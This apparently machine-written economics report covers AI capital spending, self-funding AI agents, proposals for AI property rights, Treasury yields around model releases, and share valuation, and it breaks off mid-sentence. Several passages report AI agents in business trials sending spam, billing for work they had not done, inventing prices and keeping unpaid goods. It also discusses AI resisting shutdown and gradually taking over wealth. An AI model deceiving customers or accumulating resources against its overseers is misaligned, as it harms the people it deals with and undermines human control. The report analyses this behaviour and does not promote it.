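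*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasters expected them to spend about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter warn that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match the spending.

Spending on this scale can use up all the cash that even a very profitable firm brings in. If a firm's operations bring in $100 billion and it spends $120 billion on data centres, its free cash flow is minus $20 billion. It has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings to make up the difference.

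A firm can need outside money even if its machines would eventually pay for themselves. In the robot example, an owner who reinvests everything can grow by only 10% a year, because $100 worth of robots earns $40 and loses $30 in value. To double the stock in a year, the owner has to buy $130 worth of new robots and raise $90 of that from outside. A company growing as fast as Anthropic would probably need outside investors even if all its spending proved profitable.

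Whether the economy has reached breakaway depends on where those investors got their money. Suppose an AI company sells $10 billion of new shares. If workers buy the shares through their pension contributions, the money comes from wages. If a chipmaker buys them with its profits, or a rich family with its dividends, the money comes from capital income. The same would be true if AI agents could own money and bought the shares with their earnings.

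An AI company's spending is income for other firms. The $5 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute went to suppliers who could reinvest any profit from it. An AI company could therefore lose money every year while the AI industry as a whole paid for its own growth. And a profitable AI company might depend on power stations that workers' pension savings had paid for. To find out whether AI income is funding the industry's growth, economists would have to trace saving across the whole economy back to wages or capital income, because a company's accounts don't record how its investors earned their money.

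## AI agents that earn, hold and invest money

In the cases so far, the income from AI has gone to the people and companies that own it. They spend some of that income, pay tax and eventually leave the rest to their heirs. An AI agent that kept its own earnings would have no heirs and might spend very little, so its savings could grow faster than people's. Given enough time, it could own a large part of the economy.

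The agent would first have to earn more than it costs to run and be legally able to keep the surplus, and neither is normally true today.

### Paying for its own computing

Conway Research's *Automaton*, released in February 2026, is free software for building an agent that must cover its own costs. On its first run, the program creates a digital wallet on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, and prompts the agent's creator for a name and a first instruction. An AI model then repeatedly reads the agent's balance and history, chooses an action, carries it out and checks the result. The agent can write programs, register web addresses and send payments, and it pays for its server and for each use of the AI model.

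When its balance runs low, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. Close to zero, it does the bare minimum while looking for any source of income, and at zero it stops. An agent that does well can rent another server, put money into a new wallet and start a second agent, which then has to support itself.

Conway Research gives every agent three fixed rules. The agent must never harm people, must earn its money through honest work that others willingly pay for, and must never deceive anyone. If it can't earn money without doing harm, it must let its balance run out.

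The project's description gives no figures for what any of these agents has earned. A creator can also top up an agent's balance with a single command, so an agent that runs for months may be running on its creator's money rather than its own earnings.

### Six agents with $600 each

A Japanese research project tried something similar in the spring of 2026. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each had a long-term memory, internet access, a way to take payments and $600. The researchers set no tasks, but they created accounts for the agents and repaired failures. Every use of the AI model cost money, and an agent that spent its last dollar counted as dead.

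The project's own paper, which follows the six agents to mid-June, reports that none earned enough to keep going on its $600. From 9 May the researchers gave each agent an allowance of $15 a day. In June a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by one of the agents, called sami, which was enough to run it for eight hours. This contradicts a popular version of the story, in which the other five agents stopped running and sami supported itself by freelancing. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats that version but warns that it comes from a single thread on X.

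sami's own log, samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, gives different figures. It reports one $50 job, building a small software bot for a client, and then nothing. Two publishing sites shut down its accounts, and a marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids. The $2,370 is simply 79 days at a nominal budget of $30 a day. On the paper's figures, sami could have spent only about $1,050 by then. So its income covered between 2 and 5% of its costs, depending on which figures are right. The paper also describes the later $5 sale as the first income an agent earned outside tasks the researchers had set, so the $50 job may have come through them.

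Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. Websites require phone numbers and tests that only a person is supposed to pass, so an agent acting for itself has few ways to earn. The agents were also much worse at finding useful work than at doing assigned work. In late April the researchers removed a standard instruction against self-preservation and acquiring resources, and changed how the agents read their records. The agents then did far more on their own initiative, but still earned almost nothing.

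Agents in a shorter trial had more money for computing but earned nothing. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven leading models were each given $300 and a computer, and told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They used about $2,800 worth of computing, and most were idle for more than half the time. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, though Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. None of these agents had Conway Research's rules, but the spam and false invoices show why an agent that has to earn money might need some.

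### AI-run shops

The newest test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026. Andon Labs puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see what goes wrong. In this test, three of the best available models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and email, but no help from people. It could not send unsolicited messages, and it had to sell something that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

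| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses that AI agents started lost money, and their twelve sales brought in a total of $698, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). One business sold printed funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. Astra came first because it spent the least, having calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs attributed this to pessimism more than to data.

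A 77-hour test favours doing nothing, because a business pays for its website and advertising at the start and may not win customers for weeks. Many people would also lose money if they had to start a business from scratch in that time, and the test had no human competitors for comparison.

AI-run shops with more time have also struggled. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in the city and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and ordered far too much of some goods. Good Morning America reported in April that the shop had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth. The rent was $7,500 a month, so a year's rent would use up $90,000 of the $100,000.

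Luna had forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September the shop was still losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, found that its employees were happy. An AI-run café in Stockholm makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days its AI costs at least as much to run as the café takes in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

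The most successful of these shops is the one in Anthropic's offices. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The shop did poorly at first. In the second phase, Anthropic improved the agent's software and opened machines for its staff in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. But running these shops is easier than Luna's job, because the customers already work in the building.

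Agents also do well in simulations that provide the customers. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model gets $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model that made no sales in December, finished with an average of $15,515. Some models cheated in ways that would be hard to keep up in a real business. Claude Opus 5.5 made up past prices when bargaining with suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

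Better models may soon run a shop at a profit, but the profit might not last if anybody can rent the same model. Suppose an agent earns $40 a day from translation and spends $15 of it on computing. Other people will start identical agents and undercut it until a day's translation sells for close to $15, leaving the agent almost nothing to save.

### How a small share becomes a large one

An agent that already had a large fund would not need to run a shop. Suppose it holds 0.01% of all wealth, and its fund grows ten percentage points a year faster than the total. With continuous compounding, its share after t years is

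0.01% × e^(0.10t)

To reach 1%, the share has to grow a hundredfold, which takes ln(100)/0.10, or about 46 years. It reaches 10% after about 69 years. Halving the edge would double both times.

| Yearly edge over total wealth | Years to reach 1% | Years to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 461 | 691 |
| 2 points | 230 | 345 |
| 5 points | 92 | 138 |
| 10 points | 46 | 69 |

Once the fund is large, its own growth makes total wealth grow faster, so the fund finds it harder to keep outgrowing the total by a constant margin. If the fund instead grows ten percentage points a year faster than everybody else's wealth, it reaches half of all wealth after about 92 years and 90% after about 114.

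The time needed also depends on how much money the agent starts with. If the world's wealth is $500 trillion, 0.01% of it is $50 billion. An agent that starts with $600, like sami, would need about 182 years with a ten-point edge to reach that level. An agent that someone put in charge of an existing fortune would get there much sooner.

### Where a lasting edge could come from

An investor can increase its share of wealth through skill only while others lack that skill. The average investor earns the average return, so anyone who beats the market by trading does so at other investors' expense. A fund with 1% of all wealth could beat the average by ten points a year while lowering everyone else's return by only 0.1 points. The reduction would be 1.1 points if the fund held 10% of all wealth, and ten points if it held half. Other investors would notice long before the fund reached that size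 and would hire better advisers.

If everyone can hire the same AI adviser, its skill gives nobody an edge. A company that kept its best model for its own trading could stay ahead until rivals built one as good. A ten-point edge would last 69 years only if rivals took at least that long to catch up. Large funds also find it harder to profit from what they know, because their own buying pushes prices up.

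Thrift is a more durable advantage, because other people can't remove it by buying better software. A fund grows by its return, minus what its owner spends and pays in tax. Suppose assets return 5% a year and total wealth grows 3%. An agent that earned that 5% and spent nothing would grow its wealth two points faster than the total, enough to reach 1% of all wealth in 230 years.

A higher return could make thrift matter much more. In the robot example from the last section, owners who spend a quarter of their income only maintain their stock, while an agent that spent nothing would increase its stock by 10% a year. This ten-point advantage would require no skill, but it would last only as long as the return stayed that high and most other owners kept spending.

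An agent spends mainly on computing. At $15 a day, sami uses $5,475 worth a year, so it would need about $110,000 invested at a 5% return to cover the bill. That bill would be negligible for an agent with $50 billion, but a very rich person's living costs are also small compared with their fortune. Low spending would therefore give the agent an advantage mostly over people who spend what they earn and families whose heirs spend the inheritance.

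How much an AI agent would save depends on its goals. One that aimed to have as much money as possible would reinvest everything, while one that aimed to run experiments, or to make art on a vast scale, might spend its whole income on compute.

An agent could also gain an advantage by avoiding tax. If assets return 5% and tax takes 30% of that, ordinary owners keep 3.5%, while an agent beyond the reach of the tax authorities would keep the full 5%.

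### Who owns an agent's money

Under today's law an AI agent can't own money, although it can control some. Any person or program with the secret key to an Ethereum wallet can spend the money in it. But Salib and Goldstein (2026) note in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are legally the property of the companies that create them. They cannot make binding contracts, and their owners can switch them off.

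It may become unclear who owns an AI agent. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a program that collects news, sends out a newsletter and takes payments. If the record of its ownership disappeared, it would keep publishing and collecting subscriptions. Some owners might lose the record on purpose. Fagan cites the economist Tyler Cowen's worry that people will program an AI to serve them and then renounce ownership to avoid tax.

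Fagan thinks old property rules can deal with this. When a program has a traceable owner, whatever it produces should belong to that owner, just as a calf belongs to the cow's owner. When nobody can trace the owner, the program should go to the first person who gains access to it and takes charge of it. If a program would cost more to capture than it is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty. Under these rules, an agent with savings of its own would be valuable to whoever caught it.

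### The case for letting AI systems own property

Salib and Goldstein would give advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, all of which corporations already have. Their main reason is human safety. They have in mind systems that are at least as capable as people and whose goals partly conflict with their owners' goals. A company would want to switch off or reprogram such a system, and the system would have reason to resist, so each might try to disable the other first.

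As a made-up example, suppose people and AI each get 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1, although both could have had 3.

If the two sides can also trade, and trade is worth 5 to each as long as neither attacks, then peace is worth 8 to each. That is twice what a side gets by attacking a peaceful partner. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people supply computing power, which the AI can use for its own goals, and the AI supplies a cure for a cancer. Contract rights matter because neither side would hand over anything valuable without some way to enforce the deal. Trade does not make peace certain, since a side that expects an attack still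 does better by attacking.

They argue that a right not to be switched off would be less useful, because people could not convincingly promise to respect it as AI improved, and because it would help one side only at the other's expense.

This argument holds only if people have something that AI wants to buy. If trade were worth only 0.5 to the AI, it would get 3.5 from peace, less than the 4 it would still get from attacking. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may stay better than AI at some valuable tasks, and would keep a comparative advantage in some tasks even if AI became better at all of them. But comparative advantage sets no minimum on what a day of human work is worth, as the essay-marking example showed.

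Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that people could live entirely on returns from capital, without working, and that AI systems would leave that capital alone to protect their own. Assadi compares this to the other 49 American states leaving Alaska's wealth alone, which is roughly $1 trillion. They could easily win a war against Alaska, but if they took everything from Alaskans, nobody else would feel that their property was safe, and people would stop working and investing. An AI system with savings would have the same reason not to rob people, because its own savings could be taken next.

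Assadi also expects property rights to make AI companies more careful. If AI systems could keep their wages, a company would recover its training costs only from systems that wanted to pay it back, so it would have to build systems that shared its aims.

The protection would fail if one AI system became powerful enough to take everything by itself, since it would have nobody to fear. Assadi puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10%. The protection would also fail if AI systems coordinated well enough not to need property law, or agreed to respect only one another's property. Assadi considers these outcomes less likely if many kinds of AI develop gradually and work alongside people.

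People have some historical reason to worry about the last possibility. In the 1830s the United States took the Cherokees' land despite its treaties with them, while white Americans' property stayed secure. Assadi answers that this was a mistake that hurt the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers and the wars with them got worse. Even if that is true, it didn't stop the government from taking the land, and the Cherokees did not get it back.

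### If AI systems came to own nearly everything

If AI systems had secure property rights and saved more than people did, the compounding described above would eventually give them most property without any theft. Granting them these rights might therefore prevent them from taking over violently but still let them do so slowly and legally.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that people would gain from giving AI systems rights, even though the systems would take part of the economy's income. It compares AI systems that work for owners with serfs and slaves, who had little reason to work hard or invent anything. One study it cites found that the end of serfdom raised Russia's output by nearly 18%. If AI systems with rights consumed half of everything, people would still be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been otherwise. If rights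 raised growth from 3% to 5% a year, the economy would reach that point after 36 years. If AI systems consumed 90% instead of half, people would have to wait about 120 years to be better off.

The comparison with serfs is the weak part of this argument, because serfs get tired and have families to feed, while today's AI models do a great deal of work without pay. Wages would make an AI system work harder only if it had its own goals that money could help it achieve. Windfall Trust thinks AI systems are likely to have such goals, because nobody yet knows how to build AI whose goals reliably match people's.

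People could also become much richer while their share of wealth shrank. In the example where an agent reaches 90% of all wealth after 114 years, everybody else's wealth might still grow 3% a year, making it about thirty times larger by the end. That growth would be possible only if the agent got ahead by saving, because extra returns from trading would come at the expense of other people's returns. People would also have to compete with much richer buyers for things in fixed supply, such as land.

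Windfall Trust proposes to address the inequality by taxing AI systems' wealth and redistributing it, as governments can do with people's wealth. If AI systems' wealth grew two percentage points faster each year because they saved more, an extra yearly tax of 2% on what they own would cancel that advantage. But a government could collect the tax only from agents it could find, and a parliament might hesitate to tax the owners of 90% of the economy. Such a tax would be much easier to pass while AI systems still owned almost nothing.

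## Government bond yields and interest rates

In the last section, how fast an AI agent's savings could grow depended largely on the return it earned. The most basic return in an economy is the interest on government debt. A Treasury, or US government bond, pays the same amount whether AI companies thrive or go bankrupt. Its price can still respond to AI, because the buyer gives up money now for money later, and AI could change how much people will want that later money.

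A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures. A bond that pays $100 in a year yields 5% if it costs $95.24, but only 3.1% if buyers bid the price up to $97. Yields therefore fall when people want to save more. Payments on some Treasuries, known as TIPS, rise in line with consumer prices, so their yields are real interest rates.

Bond prices are easier to interpret than share prices, which depend on profits as well as interest rates. A Treasury's payments are fixed, so its price depends almost entirely on the interest rate.

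### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save this year, and some would like to borrow. People who expect to be dead next year have little reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this reasoning to AI, which could bring very fast growth or, as some researchers fear, human extinction. In the standard model the real interest rate is roughly

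r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting, and g is yearly consumption growth. γ is risk aversion, which in this model also measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. δ is the yearly chance of extinction.

When γ is 1, doubling somebody's income halves the value of an extra dollar. Suppose impatience is 1% and growth is 2%. People will be 2% richer next year, so a dollar then is worth 98 cents to them now, and impatience lowers this to 97 cents. A bond that pays $100 next year sells for $97 and yields 3%. If growth is 30%, the same bond sells for $76 and yields 31%.

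| | Interest rate if risk aversion is 1 | Interest rate if risk aversion is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 3% | 5% |
| 2% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction | 4% | 6% |
| 30% growth | 31% | 61% |

We could not infer from a very high interest rate alone whether investors expected rapid economic growth or a high risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 1, 30% growth would raise interest rates as much as 2% growth combined with a 28% yearly chance of extinction.

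Uncertainty lowers the rate, because people save more when they fear bad years. The fuller version of the rule subtracts γ²/2 times the variance of growth. If γ is 2 and growth typically strays ten percentage points from its average, this lowers the rate by two points. News that raised expected growth from 2% to 2.5% would add one point, so the rate would fall if the news also made growth that uncertain.

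### What low rates suggested in 2023

In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that the low long-term real interest rates of the time meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly wrong about how soon it would come. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors collectively know.)

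Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put the US ten-year real interest rate at 1.6%, and noted that Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a yield of −2.4%. At that yield, £100 invested for 50 years would be worth about £30 in real terms. People who were confident of either explosive growth or extinction would have been very unlikely to lend on those terms.

The inference depends on whether interest rates follow expected growth, which earlier studies had doubted. Many of those studies estimated real rates by subtracting an inflation forecast based on past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds where they existed. Elsewhere, they subtracted professional inflation forecasts from a survey covering 89 countries. They also adjusted for the risk of government default.

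When forecasters raised their estimate of a country's long-run growth by one percentage point, its real interest rate typically rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of 0.53. At that average, growth of 30% instead of 2% would add about 15 points to the interest rate, rather than the 28 points it would add if rates rose one-for-one with growth, though no country in the data came close to 30% growth. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. A test of cause and effect using patents was unfinished in the 2023 draft.

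The evidence on extinction is less direct. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. They also cite a study in which people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that individuals invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show how a whole economy would respond.

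The June 2026 version of the paper seems to leave the argument largely unchanged. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that it still finds higher real rates in countries with higher expected growth. An appendix lists cases in which faster growth would leave rates unchanged or lower them. For example, people might care only about how their income compares with their neighbours', or new products might keep an extra dollar as valuable as before. The 2023 draft already discussed both cases.

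### Yields around AI model releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields moved around major AI model releases. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, starting with ChatGPT.

Yields fell around these AI model releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Such an early fall is plausible because outsiders sometimes see a model before its release. METR, for instance, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

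A new model can also disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. They checked whether the typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the date moved earlier.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and much other news moved bonds in those years. For example, GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi therefore drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the original thirty, and checked how often chance alone produced as large a change in yields. The table gives the results, corrected for testing many kinds of bond.

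| Releases | Probability by chance, three weeks either side | Probability by chance, six weeks either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| 17 that brought general AI closer | 0.7% | 4% |
| 13 that pushed it further away | 98% | 74% |

Release dates may not be random, since a company might rush out a model when a rival releases one. Another test therefore keeps the dates fixed and shifts the whole record of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. Here, the probability for the 17 good-news releases is 3% over the shorter period and 12% over the longer one. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked releases by how far they moved the Metaculus forecast. Over the shorter period, long-term yields tended to fall most around the releases that did most to bring forward the forecast arrival of general AI, but over the longer period the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance.

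The evidence that yields fall in the weeks just around a release is fairly strong, but the evidence that they stay down for six weeks is weaker. The result doesn't depend on any single release, though leaving out certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant. It also holds after controlling for economic surprises and stock market swings. Surprisingly, chipmaker Nvidia's share price showed no clear pattern around the same dates.

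### Lower growth or a lower chance of disaster

In the rule above, a lower interest rate means lower expected growth, a smaller chance of extinction or more uncertainty. Andrews and Farboodi think uncertainty explains little of the fall in rates they measured. In their model, uncertainty about long-run growth builds up over time, so it would lower rates more at longer horizons, but the measured fall hardly changed with the horizon.

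The remaining explanations are changes in expected growth and in the chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or a world so rich that nobody needs money. A bond is worthless to its owner in both cases. If only growth expectations changed, and risk aversion is 2, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. If only the chance of an extreme outcome changed, the average release lowered that yearly chance by 0.098 points. Over all 30 releases, the declines add up to 1.47 points of expected annual growth or 2.93 points of yearly risk.

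These numbers are hard to believe. The US economy normally grows 2 or 3% a year, so 1.47 points would be about half of its growth or more. To fall by 2.93 points, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have to start at 2.93% or more, which would mean a chance of at least 59% over 30 years. Investors could have started with a lower figure only if other news kept raising it between releases.

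Around the releases, long-term ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to inflation-protected ones (TIPS), by slightly more than chance would easily explain. A change in the probability of extinction can't explain this relative gain, because extinction would make both kinds of bond equally worthless. The gain suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

Another oddity is that yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 good-news releases, and by 0.5 points even around the other 13.

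### Open and closed models

The companies in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample mostly release closed models, which customers can use only on the company's terms. Other companies release open models. Anyone can download and run their weights, which are the numbers that training produces. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) studied 47 releases, 24 closed and 23 open.

| Releases | Change in 30-year Treasury yield |
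|---|---|
| 24 closed models | −0.13 to −0.18 percentage points |
| 23 open models | +0.11 to +0.15 percentage points |
| All 47 | No clear change |

The rise in yields after open model releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones, and both are smaller for inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS). Open models tend to be weaker, and many are Chinese, but Björkegren found that neither fact explained the difference in how yields moved.

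This is hard to explain with the simple model. Investors would have to think that closed models make fast growth or catastrophe less likely, and that open models, which use much the same technology, make them more likely. Björkegren suggests that a free model may lead many more firms to invest in AI, which would raise demand for loans. The release dates might also have happened to coincide with other news.

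Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, two companies with open models, to their sample. Yields still fell around releases that brought general AI closer, but the result was statistically weaker. Adding open models therefore weakens the evidence in both studies, though only Björkegren finds that open models push yields up.

### Frightened workers and healthier public finances

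The rule treats everybody as one average person who gains whenever the economy grows. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

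The interest rate falls because workers who own no shares expect AI to take their income. They save all they can, which Maresca calls "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" (quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*). Since they can't buy shares, they put their savings into safe assets. The growth rate in the rule is then that of these savers' own consumption. If they expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year, with impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1, the interest rate is zero, however fast the economy grows.

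Andrews and Farboodi's results fit this model well, because good news about AI would frighten workers into saving more. But the model depends on many people having no access to the stock market, since a worker who could buy a share fund with an expected return of over 20% would have less reason to hold a bond that pays almost nothing. Interest rates could also fall because rich owners save much of what they gain from AI, as in Caballero's model.

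*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, argues that AI may make the government a safer borrower. When the economy grows faster, so does tax revenue, while much government spending depends on things like how many people turn 65. The paper cites official estimates that if productivity growth were a tenth of a percentage point lower for ten years, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue, but its mandatory spending, on programmes such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion.

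Faster growth also helps the government. Kung and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, now about $32 trillion. Yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, although another calculation in the same post implies a full point. With an extra 0.5 percentage points of growth, debt would reach 124% of GDP by 2055 instead of 172%.

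Bondholders would lose this benefit if Congress gave the extra revenue away. Kung and colleagues point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years. Andrews and Farboodi's data also provide some evidence against the explanation that Treasuries became safer. If they had, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around AI releases, but its price mostly didn't change. Yields on large companies' bonds also fell, and the gap between them and Treasury yields didn't widen around good-news releases, though it probably would have if only the government had become safer.

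### A race for wealth that raises rates

In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), interest rates rise to between 10 and 16% before transformative AI arrives. This is almost the opposite of the result from the model with frightened workers, which Maresca published a year later.

In the model, AI one day takes over all work, and households then control AI workers in proportion to the capital they own on that day. Owning capital beforehand therefore brings both an ordinary return and a claim on the income that will shift from people to AI.

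Suppose AI workers will go to the owners of capital, so that buying a machine also brings a claim on future AI workers. The machine earns 2% a year, and the chance that AI arrives that year makes the claim worth another 10% of the machine's price. A bond brings no such claim, so nobody will buy one unless it pays about 12%. If AI workers were instead shared out equally, owning capital would bring no extra claim on them, and the interest rate in Maresca's simulations would be about 3%.

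The total number of AI workers is fixed in the model, so when every household saves more, each ends up with the same share as before and has consumed less in the meantime. The extra saving pays for more machines, which lowers what each machine earns. But the interest rate stays high because lenders still give up their chance at a share of the AI workers. In the earlier models in this report, interest rates and the return on machines usually moved together, but here they diverge.

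The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about which assets people can buy. In the 2025 model, every household can own the capital that brings control of AI, so bonds have to compete with it. In the 2026 model, workers can own only safe assets, so they bid up bond prices. Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". The falling yields around AI releases fit the 2026 model better, but they don't rule out a later race for wealth if more people come to believe AI will take their jobs.

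### What a real yield of 2.75% can show

On 31 March 2026 the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 2.75%. Basil Halperin gave this figure in an interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), and said it was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. The rate had also risen since the first models in Andrews and Farboodi's study came out. Yields tended to fall around the releases themselves, so other news must have pushed them up by more than those falls.

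Some of that news was about AI companies' borrowing. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported in June that yields were higher than at the start of the year partly because so many companies were selling bonds. As in Krugman's argument about data centres and housing, AI can raise interest rates by increasing demand for loans, even if nobody expects faster growth.

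How much AI companies' borrowing raises Treasury yields is disputed. PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* argues that changing expectations about the Federal Reserve explain most of the rise in yields. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reports that long-term Treasury yields had reached multi-year highs by September. It notes that AI companies' bonds affect Treasuries most when investors treat the two as close substitutes, and that they had become less alike as investors demanded higher yields from some AI companies.

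Other influences on real rates have little to do with AI. Rachel (2025), in *What next for r∗?*, estimates that changes in the supply of and demand for savings lowered real rates in rich countries by about five percentage points over half a century. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries, so part of the yield may compensate them for the risk of lending to the US government.

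Halperin's main conclusion is that markets are not confident of explosive growth within the next two decades or so. Under the simple rule, a yield of 2.75% does seem far too low for such confidence. But the yield is much weaker evidence of whether investors see a modest chance of explosive growth. The table assumes that growth is normally 2%, impatience is 1% and risk aversion is 1, and that investors see some chance that growth will jump to 30% after 15 years and stay there.

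| Chance of 30% growth after 15 years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| Certain | 16.2% |

If explosive growth happens before a 30-year bond pays out, people will be so rich that the payment is worth almost nothing to them. A 10% chance of such growth can lower the bond's price today by at most about 10%, which adds only about a third of a percentage point to its yearly yield. A 10% chance of extinction over the same period would have the same effect.

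A yield of 2.75% is compatible with quite different beliefs about AI, because nobody can observe what the yield would have been without AI. If it would have been 2%, then 2.75% fits a chance of about one in five that growth jumps to 30% after 15 years. If it would have been 2.75% anyway, the implied chance is zero.

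## AI company shares, houses and land

Unlike a Treasury, a share pays a dividend that can grow. Suppose next year's dividend is D and dividends then grow at a rate g for ever. The share price P should also grow at that rate, so a buyer earns D/P in dividends and g in price gains each year. Investors will bid up the price until this return has fallen to r, the lowest they will accept. The price is then

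P = D/(r − g)

A share that pays a $4 dividend is worth $100 if investors require a 6% return and the dividend grows 2% a year. If AI raises the dividend to $6 and its growth to 4%, but investors now require 14%, the share is worth $60. The owner's income has risen 50% while the share's price has fallen 40%, which helps someone who lives on dividends but hurts someone who was about to sell. Trammell and Patel expect the dividends of an index fund, which holds shares in many companies, to rise after full automation, but they accept that its price may fall.

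Required returns tend to rise with economic growth. If impatience is 1% and risk aversion is 1, the rule in the last section gives an interest rate of 3% when the economy grows 2% a year and 31% when it grows 30%. The table applies these rates to shares, leaving out any extra return for risk.

| | Price per $1 of dividend, risk aversion 1 | Price per $1 of dividend, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
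| Economy and dividends both grow 2% | $100 | $33.33 |
| Both grow 30% | $100 | $3.23 |
| Economy grows 30%, dividends 2% | $3.45 | $1.69 |

If risk aversion is 1, a company must grow as fast as the economy to keep its share price at the same multiple of its dividend. If risk aversion is 2, that multiple falls by 90% even for a company that grows as fast as the economy.

The companies that develop AI may not grow the fastest. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, rather than to railway owners. Developers of a new technology still tend to gain more than the average firm.

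### A boom that leaves its machines behind

Required returns could instead fall if most of the income from AI went to people who saved it. In the July 2026 version of Caballero's model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners save more as they get richer. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

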